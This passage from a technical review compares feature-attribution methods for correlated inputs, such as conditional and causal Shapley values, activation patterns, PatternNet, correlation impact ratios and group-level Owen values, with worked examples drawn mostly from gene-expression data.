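The Gaussian method is the most practical for gene data, but with 200 patients, the estimated covariance matrix can't be inverted for sets of 200 or more genes unless the analyst adjusts it. With so few patients, chance correlations between unrelated genes would typically be about 0.07 in size, so thousands of irrelevant genes could each get a little credit. The method can also miss nonlinear relationships. The banded features in the simplicity-bias experiment have little linear correlation with the label because the classes alternate along each axis, so a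 Gaussian model would give them almost no credit.

A learned generative model can represent such relationships. Chen and colleagues report that Frye and colleagues used an autoencoder to model the conditional distribution. This adds a second network to train and check. If it fills in absent features badly, the explanation will be wrong even if the network being explained is simple and well understood.

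For decision trees, one version of TreeSHAP needs less computation because it estimates conditional expectations from the number of training cases that reached each leaf. Kumar and colleagues point out that it still gives no credit to a feature the trees don't use, since the trees hold no information about that feature. Aas and colleagues warn that it can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

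### Corr-SHAP

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) combines the Gaussian approach with a different way of sampling sets. It adjusts the covariance matrix to make it more reliable in small samples, and by default replaces absent features with their conditional mean. When sampling sets of present features, it penalizes high average absolute correlation, so it draws fewer sets full of near-copies. It corrects the resulting bias by weighting each sampled set by its Shapley weight divided by its probability of selection.

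Because of this correction, the penalty should affect only the noise in the estimates once there are enough samples. Any lasting spread of credit across correlated features comes from the conditional filling.

Using the conditional mean saves computation but can distort the credits. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, with the same correlation of 0.8. When x₂ is 1, the conditional mean of x₁ is 0.8, so filling in the mean gives an output of 1, even though x₁ would exceed 0.5 only 69% of the time. At (1, 1), the exact conditional credit for the unused x₂ is 0.19, but filling in the mean raises it to 0.5. El Hamdi and colleagues tested boosted trees, which are made of such steps, but they also offer sampling as an alternative to the mean.

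In one simulation, four features had correlations of about 0.99, and only the first determined the label. Corr-SHAP divided credit among all four, while the other methods put most of it on one. El Hamdi and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the goal is to find every informative feature. But crediting only the first feature would have described the rule behind the labels more accurately. In a second simulation, the label depended on the sum of five correlated features, and Corr-SHAP's more even split matched the rule better.

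The evidence for greater accuracy is thin. On all four datasets, two simulated and two medical, the reported median ratio of Corr-SHAP's attributions to Kernel SHAP's was 1.00. This compares the size of the attributions, and says little about whether the right features received them. The paper makes no comparison with exact conditional values, although the diabetes dataset has only eight features and therefore 256 possible sets. (A similarly named method, CorrSHAP, which Hasić, in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, describes, uses correlations between image regions mainly to speed up the calculation.)

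### Suppressors

Conditional values can give credit to a feature that is unrelated to the target. A suppressor is such a feature, which a model uses to cancel noise in another one. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a diabetes test on patients who may have eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake at breakfast is independent of diabetes and averages 60 grams. A reading of 129 is halfway between the averages for people without diabetes (109) and with it (149), so the reading alone leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. If the patient ate only 10 grams of carbohydrates, breakfast can't explain the reading, and the probability rises to 99.8%. If they ate 110 grams, it falls almost to zero.

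With the best possible prediction as the output, the credit for carbohydrates is +0.42 in the first case and −0.075 in the second. The credit correctly reflects that breakfast helps to interpret the glucose reading, but it isn't evidence of any link between breakfast and diabetes. A reader could wrongly conclude from it that a large breakfast protects against the disease. Interventional values can mislead in the same way, because an accurate model uses carbohydrate intake.

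Martin and Haufe's alternative treats the other features as if an experimenter had set them. If someone sets a patient's glucose by hand, neither the glucose reading nor the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast carry information about diabetes, so carbohydrates get no credit. The calculation requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and assumes that the graph includes all common causes. Scoring each feature by its own relationship with the output would also avoid the problem but would miss features that are informative only in combination.

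### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values also use a causal graph to divide credit among correlated features. As Kumar and colleagues describe them, these values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example f = x₁ at (1, 1), suppose x₂ causes x₁. Then x₂ always comes first and gets 0.8, leaving 0.2 for x₁. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Ordinary conditional Shapley values average these two results, giving 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂.

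An analyst with only partial knowledge can restrict the order of some features and leave the rest free. But reversing one arrow here moves 0.8 of the credit, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, use all the feature orders but define v(S) as the expected output after a real-world intervention sets the features in S to their observed values. This intervention also affects whatever those features cause, so setting x₂ changes x₁ if x₂ causes x₁, but not if the two only share a cause. Janzing and colleagues' interventions change only the numbers entered into the model, so setting one feature doesn't change the others.

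### Causal integrated gradients

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, bring the same kind of knowledge to a gradient method. They train a separate model to predict each feature from its direct causes, then split each feature's movement from the baseline into a predicted part and a remainder. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ × ∂xᵢ/∂α dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ × ∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα dα

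The first term uses only the part of xᵢ's movement that its causes don't explain. The second adds xᵢ's influence through each feature j that it directly causes. In the example, x₁ moves from 0 to 1, and x₂ predicts 0.8 of that movement. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₁ gets a credit of 0.2 and x₂ gets 0.8, which still add up to the change in output.

The causal methods differ in how they treat each source of a correlation of 0.8:

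| Source of the correlation | Asymmetric Shapley | Causal Shapley | Causal integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| An unmeasured variable causes both | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The main advantage of the gradient version is speed. On a dataset of 6,941 genes, it took 3.8 hours to explain 5,090 cells, including 1.8 hours to train the model of the causal relationships. Michiels and colleagues judged conditional and causal Shapley values infeasible at that scale.

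Causal integrated gradients was tested on simulated cells in which a known set of transcription factors (proteins that control gene activity) drove development. It scored 97.8 at finding the genes for these factors, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. This was higher than any other method tested, but causal integrated gradients was the only one with access to the true network of gene regulation.

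No true network was available for real blood cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, so they built a graph from a database of known interactions. Their method ranked the responding transcription factors higher than DeepSHAP or integrated gradients did. It was worse at finding the genes whose own activity changed, so the standard methods would be better for finding markers of exposure. In B cells, 63% of its top 50 genes had changed, compared with 98% for DeepSHAP and 96% for integrated gradients.

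To see what happens when the graph is wrong, Michiels and colleagues altered the arrows among the driving genes in the simulation. The scores fell from 97.8 to:

| Share of arrows altered | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most damage. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows are nearly harmless because they connect variables with no real relationship, so their fitted weights are close to zero. That should hold for unrelated genes, but not for two genes with a common cause. In the last row of the earlier table, a false arrow from x₂ to x₁ would pick up the real correlation of 0.8 and give x₂ most of the credit.

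Even with a correct causal graph, causal integrated gradients can concentrate credit in a new way. Suppose the model is ½x₁ + ½x₂, and x₁ completely determines x₂, with the two always equal. At (1, 1), conditional Shapley values give 0.5 to each feature, and causal Shapley values give 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. Causal integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, although half of the output comes directly from x₂. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method may give too little credit to features in the middle of a causal chain.

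The method also helps little with a group of genes that rise and fall together because of a regulator nobody measured. A correct graph has no arrows between those genes, and without arrows the method is the same as ordinary integrated gradients. If the network uses one gene from the group, that gene still gets all the credit.

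## Recovering groups from correlations with the model's output

Suppose an unmeasured regulator drives ten genes, and a network uses only one of them. Causal integrated gradients gives that gene all the credit, while conditional Shapley values divide the credit among all ten. A simpler method, correlating each gene with the network's output across patients, can recover the other nine without dividing the credit. Any gene correlated with the one the network uses will also tend to be correlated with the output.

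Haufe and colleagues proposed this for linear models and called the result an activation pattern. Their paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), was for researchers who decode mental states from brain recordings.

### The activation pattern of a linear model

Write the model as f = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The activation pattern is

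a = Σw / Var(f)

For feature i, the product Σw adds up Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) × wⱼ over all features j. Covariance is linear, so this sum equals the covariance of xᵢ with the whole weighted sum, which is the output:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f) / Var(f)

Dividing each covariance by Var(f) rescales them all equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The result is the slope from regressing the feature on the output, or the average change in xᵢ when the output is higher by 1. Covariances depend on units, so it usually makes sense to standardise the features first.

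Take two copies of a signal with variance 1, and a model with weights (1, 0). Every entry of the covariance matrix is 1, so

Σw = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0, 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 1)

The output also has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 1), which includes the unused copy. The models (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 2x₁ − x₂ produce the same output, so they have the same pattern, regardless of how training divided the weight between the copies.

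Dilution disappears too, because pattern values don't have to add up to the prediction. Suppose the output is the average of ten copies plus 0.2 times an unrelated gene, and every feature has variance 1. When all the features equal 1 and the baseline is 0, the attribution rules give each copy 0.1 and the unrelated gene 0.2. Each copy's covariance with the output is 1, and the unrelated gene's is 0.2. But the ten copies now fill a top-ten list.

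Activation patterns are not faithful in the sense used so far. In the model with weights (1, 0), replacing x₂ with random numbers would not change the output, even though its pattern value is 1. A feature with a high pattern value also need not cause the disease. If x₂ is a gene that merely shares a regulator with x₁, a drug that blocks x₂ might not help patients.

### Removing suppressors

The activation pattern also removes some features that attribution methods credit. Let

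x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

where s is the signal and d is noise independent of it. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Judged by its weight, x₂ matters as much as x₁. But Cov(x₁, s) = Var(s) and Cov(x₂, s) = 0, so the pattern is (1, 0) and the suppressor disappears.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. An attribution map could highlight both regions, and a doctor might conclude that the unaffected region is diseased. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that such attributions can't straightforwardly be used to check a model against expert knowledge, because an expert has no reason to expect a suppressor among the important features.

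An engineer might still want to know about the probe, because if it broke and read 0, the output would change from s to s + d. The pattern would not have shown this. The result also depends on the noise being independent of the signal. If s and d both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3, the pattern becomes (1.3, 0.3).

### How much of the pattern comes from the model

For some models, the activation pattern is the same as an ordinary one-feature-at-a-time analysis of the data. Ordinary least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature, so

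Cov(xᵢ, f) = Cov(xᵢ, y)

where y is the target. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that separates two classes with a weighted sum, behaves similarly. Gjølbye and colleagues give its unregularised weights as Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages. Multiplying by Σ cancels the inverse and leaves the difference between the averages, which anyone could compute without training a model.

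The equality also holds for a network that outputs the true average outcome for every input. The closer a network comes to this ideal, the less its activation pattern adds to a standard association test.

Comparing a gene's correlation with the disease to its correlation with the network's output can reveal signals the network missed. Suppose two independent signals predict the disease and the network has learned only the first. Genes that carry the second signal will correlate with the disease but not with the output. The comparison works less well within a correlated group, where a gene the network doesn't use still correlates with both.

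### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended activation patterns to deep networks. They started from the suppressor example above and showed that plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP give the wrong answer even for its simple linear model.

Their method computes a separate pattern for every unit, using the unit's inputs x and its output y before the ReLU. A unit's weights only need to cancel noise when the unit is active, so they fit one pattern to the cases where y is positive and another to the rest. The pattern for the positive cases is

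a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

where E₊ is an average over the positive cases and E is an average over all cases. PatternNet then runs the usual backward pass for gradients with these patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution instead uses each weight multiplied by its pattern value.

The difference between PatternNet and PatternAttribution matters for correlated groups. In a linear model with weights (1, −1) and pattern (1, 0), both methods remove the suppressor, which is the second feature. If the two features are instead copies of each other, with weights (1, 0) and pattern (1, 1), PatternNet highlights both, but PatternAttribution multiplies the second pattern value by a weight of 0 and highlights only the first. Someone looking for the whole group would therefore need PatternNet.

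Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. In the first test, they removed the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well a linear model could still predict the unit's output from the rest. In the higher layers, the fitted patterns removed much more of the information than the direction of the weights, which did little better than a random direction.

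In the second test, they divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with the most credited. PatternAttribution lowered the network's confidence much faster than the other methods. A version with only one pattern per unit did worse than methods that use no patterns, so separating active from inactive cases was essential. However, this is a deletion test, and the photographs have no list of correct pixels to check against, so it provides no evidence about whether PatternNet recovers whole correlated groups.

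### Interactions and PatternLocal

A covariance over the whole dataset can miss features that matter only in combination. Gjølbye and colleagues use three features,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

where s₁, s₂ and d are independent with mean 0, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. A model can compute the product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), with x₃ as a suppressor. Raising s₁ raises the product when s₂ is positive and lowers it when s₂ is negative. These effects cancel over the dataset, so all three features have zero covariance with the product, and the activation pattern is empty.

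Their remedy, PatternLocal, computes a pattern around one input at a time:

1. Fit a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour near the input. LIME, a method that fits such a model to outputs for partly masked copies of the input, can do this, as can Kernel SHAP or a gradient.
2. Apply the linear model to real training cases to get ỹ = w · x, and give more weight to cases that resemble the input.
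3. Regress each feature on ỹ over these weighted cases.

With a ridge penalty λ for stability, the result is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 2. At an input where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient of the product is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor gets as much weight as x₁. Using the covariances of the full dataset, the pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

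Gjølbye and colleagues' proof assumes that the features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole dataset. Giving more weight to nearby cases changes those covariances. If all three latent variables are Gaussian with variance 1, and the weighting is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the pattern is proportional to (1.27, 2, 0.36), so part of the suppressor's credit remains. As the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, the pattern goes back to (1, 2, 1). Correlated groups are affected in the same way. With this weighting, an unused feature whose correlation with the used one is 0.8 gets 0.59 times as much credit as the used one, compared with 0.8 times over the full dataset. The neighbourhood has to be narrow enough to capture the interaction but wide enough to preserve the correlations, and there may be no width that does both.

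On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64 × 64 images that hide block shapes in noise, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But when the shapes moved and the noise was spatially correlated, simple edge-detection filters did as well as PatternLocal or better.

The results were less favourable on brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far credit would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest distance in the image, and how much credit fell outside them. Lower scores are better on both measures. They calculated both scores for the full maps and again for only the parts with importance above 0.9, on a scale up to 1.

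| Method | Distance, full map | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside lesions, full map | Outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.171 | 90% | 57% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.158 | 90% | 55% |

PatternLocal had the shortest distance only above the cutoff. Even there, it placed more credit outside the lesions than the three gradient-based methods did, although their results varied greatly between images. PatternLocal also worked with patches of pixels, which rarely fit a lesion exactly. For every method with adjustable settings, the researchers chose the settings whose attributions best matched the true lesions on validation images. A hospital could not do this without already knowing where the lesions were. Both benchmarks penalise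 credit in the wrong place, so they test the removal of suppressors more than the recovery of unused copies.

### The correlation impact ratio

A second approach to correlation-based scoring skips the weights altogether. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose ExCIR, which needs only a table of feature values and the model's outputs. It first centres each feature and the output on the midpoint between their quartiles, which limits the influence of outliers. For each case, it multiplies the centred feature by the centred output to get a product p. The score, called the correlation impact ratio (CIR), is

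CIR = ½ × (1 + Σp / Σ|p|)

This equals the sum of the positive products divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the products. If the products for three cases are 3, 1 and −1, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the feature and the output are always on the same side of their centres, and ½ means that they have no overall tendency to be on the same side or on opposite sides. A feature that is always on the opposite side from the output scores 0, so sorting from highest to lowest puts some of the most informative features at the bottom. Ranking by distance from ½ would avoid this.

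Exact copies of a feature always get the same CIR, whichever one the model uses. In a test with duplicated features, both copies scored 0.801. The later MCIR gives both copies 0.

The block version, BlockCIR, scores a predefined group by adding up the products of all its members before taking the ratio:

BlockCIR = ½ × (1 + Σp over all members / Σ|p| over all members)

The group's score is a weighted average of its members' own scores, so adding copies of a feature doesn't inflate it. But members that move in opposite directions cancel. If a pathway contains one gene that follows the output exactly and another that moves exactly opposite to it, the pathway scores ½, the same as pure noise. Flipping the second gene's sign before computing the score would fix this.

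Sengupta and colleagues evaluated ExCIR on 29 datasets of text, images, signals and tables. Using only 20% to 40% of the rows usually preserved most of the top-ranked features and was three to nine times faster. However, ExCIR's top features were less useful for prediction than those chosen by the six other methods. With only the eight highest-ranked features, accuracy averaged 0.622 for ExCIR and between 0.729 and 0.769 for the others. Copies crowding out other signals could explain part of the gap, and so could ExCIR's low ranking of features that move against the output.

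They also report failures. In a test with a confounder, a variable that affects several others and so makes them correlate, two features scored 0.997 and 0.999. In a test where the output followed a sine wave, the feature scored 0.0046, which they interpret as a missed nonlinear relationship. That score doesn't fit their formula, which should give about ½ for a relationship with no overall direction.

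A follow-up, Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, changes the definition. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the feature and the output, and m for the midpoint between those averages, the new score is

CIR = n[(x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)²] / [Σ(x − m)² + Σ(y − m)²]

This formula contains no product of x and y, so shuffling a feature's values among patients would destroy its relationship with the output but leave the score unchanged. A feature identical to the output scores 0, because their averages are equal. According to the paper's theorems, the score rises with the squared correlation, which can't be true of the formula as printed.

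The follow-up also redefines BlockCIR. The new version takes a weighted average of a group's members, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, chosen so that the average correlates as strongly as possible with the output. It then computes the CIR of that average. In simulated data from 20 vehicle sensors, the ten highest-ranked sensors had nearly equal scores, from 0.127 for the brake down to 0.111. The group scores differed much more, with 0.428 for controls, 0.226 for environment and 0.143 for tyres. Unless the researchers' code used a different formula, these scores reflect the features' averages and spreads, and aren't evidence that the grouping found what drives the predictions.

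### Disentangled Feature Importance

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) presents a method, DFI, that takes more steps but can also detect interactions. It replaces the correlated features with independent ones, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features. DFI is meant to describe the best possible predictor rather than a particular network, and it uses a trained model only to estimate that predictor.

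The steps are easiest to follow for a linear model with weights β and standardised Gaussian features:

1. Compute independent features Z = Σ^(−½)X, where Σ^(½) is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself.
2. Score each independent feature by the variance it contributes to the output, which is the square of entry j of Σ^(½)β.
3. Give each original feature l a share of every score, weighted by the squared entry of Σ^(½) that links it to independent feature j.

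Take the model f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8. The diagonal entries of Σ^(½) are 0.894 and the others are 0.447, with squares of 0.8 and 0.2. The independent features therefore score 0.8 and 0.2. Passing these back gives

φ₁ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

φ₂ = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The unused feature gets about a third of the credit, and the two scores add up to the output's variance of 1. A conditional Shapley calculation on the explained variance gives the same split. Because the total is fixed, correlated features again dilute each other's credit, and ten exact copies would get 0.1 each. DFI also still credits suppressors. In the example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s and d each have variance 1, x₂ gets a quarter of the credit.

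For nonlinear relationships, DFI finds the independent features with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The general score is

φ_l = Σⱼ E[Var(η(Z) | all Z except Zⱼ) × (∂S_l/∂zⱼ)²]

Here η(Z) is the expected outcome given the independent features, and S_l is the expected value of original feature l. The variance measures how much the expected outcome varies when only Zⱼ can change, and the squared slope measures how strongly S_l depends on Zⱼ.

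The choice of mapping can change how much credit each feature gets. For two exact copies, Du and colleagues also work through a mapping in which the first independent feature is the shared signal and the second is pure noise. This mapping gives each copy the full credit of 1, as in an activation pattern, whereas the matrix calculation gives each ½. They acknowledge that DFI is a family of measures and recommend reporting the settings.

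In the first simulation, the outcome was 5x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The variance to explain was 25. A measure of what x₁ adds beyond the other features would fall to 9, because x₂ already supplies most of the information in x₁. DFI gave x₁ more than 16 and gave x₂ some credit, consistent with the 17 and 8 that the formula predicts. In another simulation, pairs of features mattered only through their products, and DFI ranked all five features correctly.

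Du and colleagues then analysed 611 samples of HIV to find what makes the virus resistant to the antibody VRC01. The data had 832 features in 14 groups, and 30 features were statistically significant. The leading groups described the site where the antibody binds, other sites that vary along with it, and nearby sugar attachments. An earlier analysis with a different method also linked resistance to the binding site and the sugars, which makes the result plausible, but it used the same samples. The data also had more features than samples, whereas the theory behind the significance tests assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the number of samples grows. Du and colleagues list high-dimensional data as a limitation.

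### Expanding a short list with co-expression modules

Biologists often already know which genes vary together. Weighted gene co-expression network analysis (WGCNA), which Bin Zhang and Steve Horvath introduced in 2005, sorts genes into groups called modules without a predictive model. A researcher can look up the modules that contain the genes on a short attribution list and examine the other genes in those modules.

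The analysis starts with the correlation between every pair of genes across samples. It turns each correlation into a connection strength by raising its absolute value to a power β:

connection = |correlation|^β

This soft threshold weakens low correlations without cutting them off at a fixed point. With β = 6, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.016. Researchers commonly choose β so that a few genes have many strong connections and most have few.

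WGCNA then measures how far two genes share the same neighbours. Writing aᵢⱼ for the connection between genes i and j, and kᵢ for the sum of gene i's connections, their overlap is

(Σᵤ aᵢᵤaᵤⱼ + aᵢⱼ) / (min(kᵢ, kⱼ) + 1 − aᵢⱼ)

where u runs over all the other genes. Hierarchical clustering joins the genes with the most overlap into a tree, and cutting the tree's branches produces the modules. The score of a module in each sample is its first principal component, the weighted sum of its genes that captures as much of their variation as possible.

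Suppose a top-ten list contains three genes from a module of 80 and one gene from each of seven other modules. The list then points to eight groups rather than ten separate findings. To rank the groups, a researcher can correlate each module's score with the network's output, which amounts to an activation pattern for modules, or add up the SHAP values of each module's genes.

Looking up the modules is not enough, because correlation is not transitive. If gene A has a correlation of 0.7 with both the output and gene B, gene B can still be uncorrelated with the output. Checking each module member's own correlation with the output would catch such cases.

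The size of the groups also depends on the analyst's choices. For example, the correlation in a row of genetic variants might be 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between variants two steps apart, and so on. Starting from one variant in the middle, a cutoff of 0.7 gives a group of 7, a cutoff of 0.5 gives 13, and a cutoff of 0.3 gives 23. None of these is the true size, because the row has no natural break. With a soft threshold, the analyst must still choose where to cut the tree. The analyst must also choose the power β to which the correlations are raised. A correlation of 0.9 makes a connection 4.5 times as strong as a correlation of 0.7 when β is 6, and 20 times as strong when β is 12.

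### Confounders and chance

Brain tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease tends to contain fewer neurons. Genes that are active mainly in neurons therefore appear less active, even if each surviving neuron behaves normally. Suppose the share of neurons in a sample has a correlation of 0.8 with every such gene and −0.6 with a network's output. If nothing else connects them, each gene will have a correlation of 0.8 × −0.6 = −0.48 with the output and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with every other gene in the group. Hundreds of genes could then form one large module that seems strongly related to the prediction, although they share only the type of cell they come from.

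Chance correlations add smaller errors. With 200 patients and 10,000 genes unrelated to the output, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.27, so a correlation of 0.2 is weak evidence that a gene is related to the output.

If the share of neurons is known, a researcher can use it to predict each gene's activity and the output, subtract those predictions, and correlate what remains. In this example, every correlation between a gene and the output then falls to zero. But neuron loss is itself part of Alzheimer's disease, so this correction could also remove genes that help cause the disease.

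## Giving credit to groups instead of single features

When ten redundant genes split the credit, adding up their scores ranks the group above an unrelated gene that outranked each of them. Other ways of scoring a group can give different results, even for a very simple function.

### Three ways to score a group

Suppose a model multiplies three features, f = x₁x₂x₃, and x₁ and x₂ form a group. The output is 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 if any feature is set to its baseline of 0. So if the features are added one at a time, in any order, the last one gets all the credit.

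The simplest way to credit a group is to add up its members' attributions. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓ and the group gets ⅔. Integrated gradients gives the same result.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, instead treat each group as one player in the Shapley calculation. The pair and x₃ are then the only players, and each comes last in one of the two possible orders. Writing ∅ for no features present, the group's credit is

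½[v({x₁, x₂}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({x₁, x₂, x₃}) − v({x₃})] = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides credit between groups in the same way and then divides each group's share among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent method, which averages over only the orders that keep each group's members next to each other. This rules out two of the six orders, x₁x₃x₂ and x₂x₃x₁. In the other four, x₃ comes last twice, and x₁ and x₂ come last once each.

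| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Group {x₁, x₂} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, then sum | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Each group as one player | – | – | ½ | ½ |
| Owen value | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ |

If x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of the same thing, ½ seems the better answer, because a second measurement shouldn't add credit. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value for such cases, where several features belong to one channel of evidence. But if x₁ and x₂ are separate conditions that just happen to be listed under one heading, their grouping seems a poor reason to give x₃ more credit.

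Treating groups as players also greatly reduces computation. An exact Shapley value requires a sum over 2⁴⁹ sets for 50 features, but only 16 for five groups.

### When the calculations agree

In the ten-gene example, all three calculations give the group a credit of 1. Jullum and colleagues proved that summing and groupShapley agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent.

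Independence matters only for conditional Shapley values. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are exact copies, the model outputs x₁, and the average output is 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), each feature gets a conditional value of ⅓, so the values of x₁ and x₂ add up to ⅔. Treated as one player, the pair {x₁, x₂} gets ½, because x₃ alone is just as informative as the pair. With interventional values, the pair gets 1 whether its members are scored separately or as one player.

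The calculations can also agree when the model is not a sum of separate functions. If the features are independent, they differ only if at least three features interact, including two or more from one group and at least one from another. An interaction between two features gives the same credits whether the players are those features or their groups.

Jullum and colleagues tested this with ten simulated features. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model made no difference, as expected. They reported a large gap for a more complicated pairwise interaction, even with independent features. The exact values must agree in that case too, so the gap probably came from the random sampling they used to estimate v(S).

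Grouping can also remove the difference between interventional and conditional Shapley values. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proved that the two are equal if each group is one player and the groups are independent of one another. For the model f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₂, the group {x₁, x₂} gets all the credit under both definitions. A researcher with nearly independent groups can therefore use the interventional calculation and avoid estimating how thousands of genes depend on one another.

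### The same information in different columns

A group's summed credit can depend on how someone arranged the data. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, illustrate this with credit scoring. One feature counts payments less than three months late, another counts payments more than three months late, and a third is income. Their model is

f = σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

where σ is the sigmoid function. At (0, 40, 20), either x₂ or x₃ alone brings the output close to 1. Each gets a Shapley value of about ½, so the two late-payment features together get ½.

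If x₁ is replaced with the total number of late payments, the input becomes (40, 40, 20) and the model becomes σ(−10 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which gives the same prediction. Any one of the three features is enough to bring the prediction close to 1, so each gets ⅓ of the credit and the two late-payment features together get ⅔. If the late-payment features count as one player, they get ½ in both versions.

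This change does not affect integrated gradients, but replacing a feature with a ratio does. In a bankruptcy example, replacing retained earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets lowered the group's summed credit from 0.58 to 0.49.

Chen, Chen and Ye also explained a prediction for a real loan applicant with nine late payments, then made one of those payments even later. The summed credit for late payments fell under both Shapley values and integrated gradients, although the applicant's record had worsened. The group's Owen value didn't fall. If a model always treats later payments as worse, the change can only raise the outputs that include the group and doesn't affect the others.

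### The group rescale rule

Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained their Alzheimer's and breast cancer networks in terms of biological pathways by adding up the credits of the genes in each pathway. They did this with the group rescale rule in G-DeepSHAP, their extension of DeepSHAP to chains of different models. Genes that belong to no pathway go into a residual group.

Some genes belong to several pathways, so their credit counts more than once. To correct the total, the rule multiplies every group's sum by

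(sum of all gene credits) / (sum of all group sums)

Suppose genes A, B, C and D have credits of 3, 2, 1 and 2. One pathway contains A and B, another contains B and C, and D is in neither, so it forms the residual group. The group sums are 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10 instead of 8 because B is counted twice. Multiplying each sum by 8/10 gives 4, 2.4 and 1.6. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would increase the excess.) The residual group loses credit even though D was never counted twice.

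The rule can fail when credits have different signs. For example, if A, B and C have credits of 3, −2 and 1 and there is no D, the two pathways' sums are 1 and −1, so the fraction is 2/0, which is undefined.

For Alzheimer's disease, the leading pathways included the citric acid cycle, which cells use to release energy, and purine metabolism. For breast cancer, they included purine metabolism and a system that breaks down proteins. Earlier studies had linked these pathways to the diseases, so the results are plausible. A comparison with random gene sets of the same sizes would be a stronger test, because a large pathway is more likely to include an influential gene by chance.

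### Adding before or after taking absolute values

To rank groups over a whole dataset, an analyst has to decide when to take absolute values. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, add up the members' contributions within each case first:

I_G = average over cases of |sum of the members' contributions|

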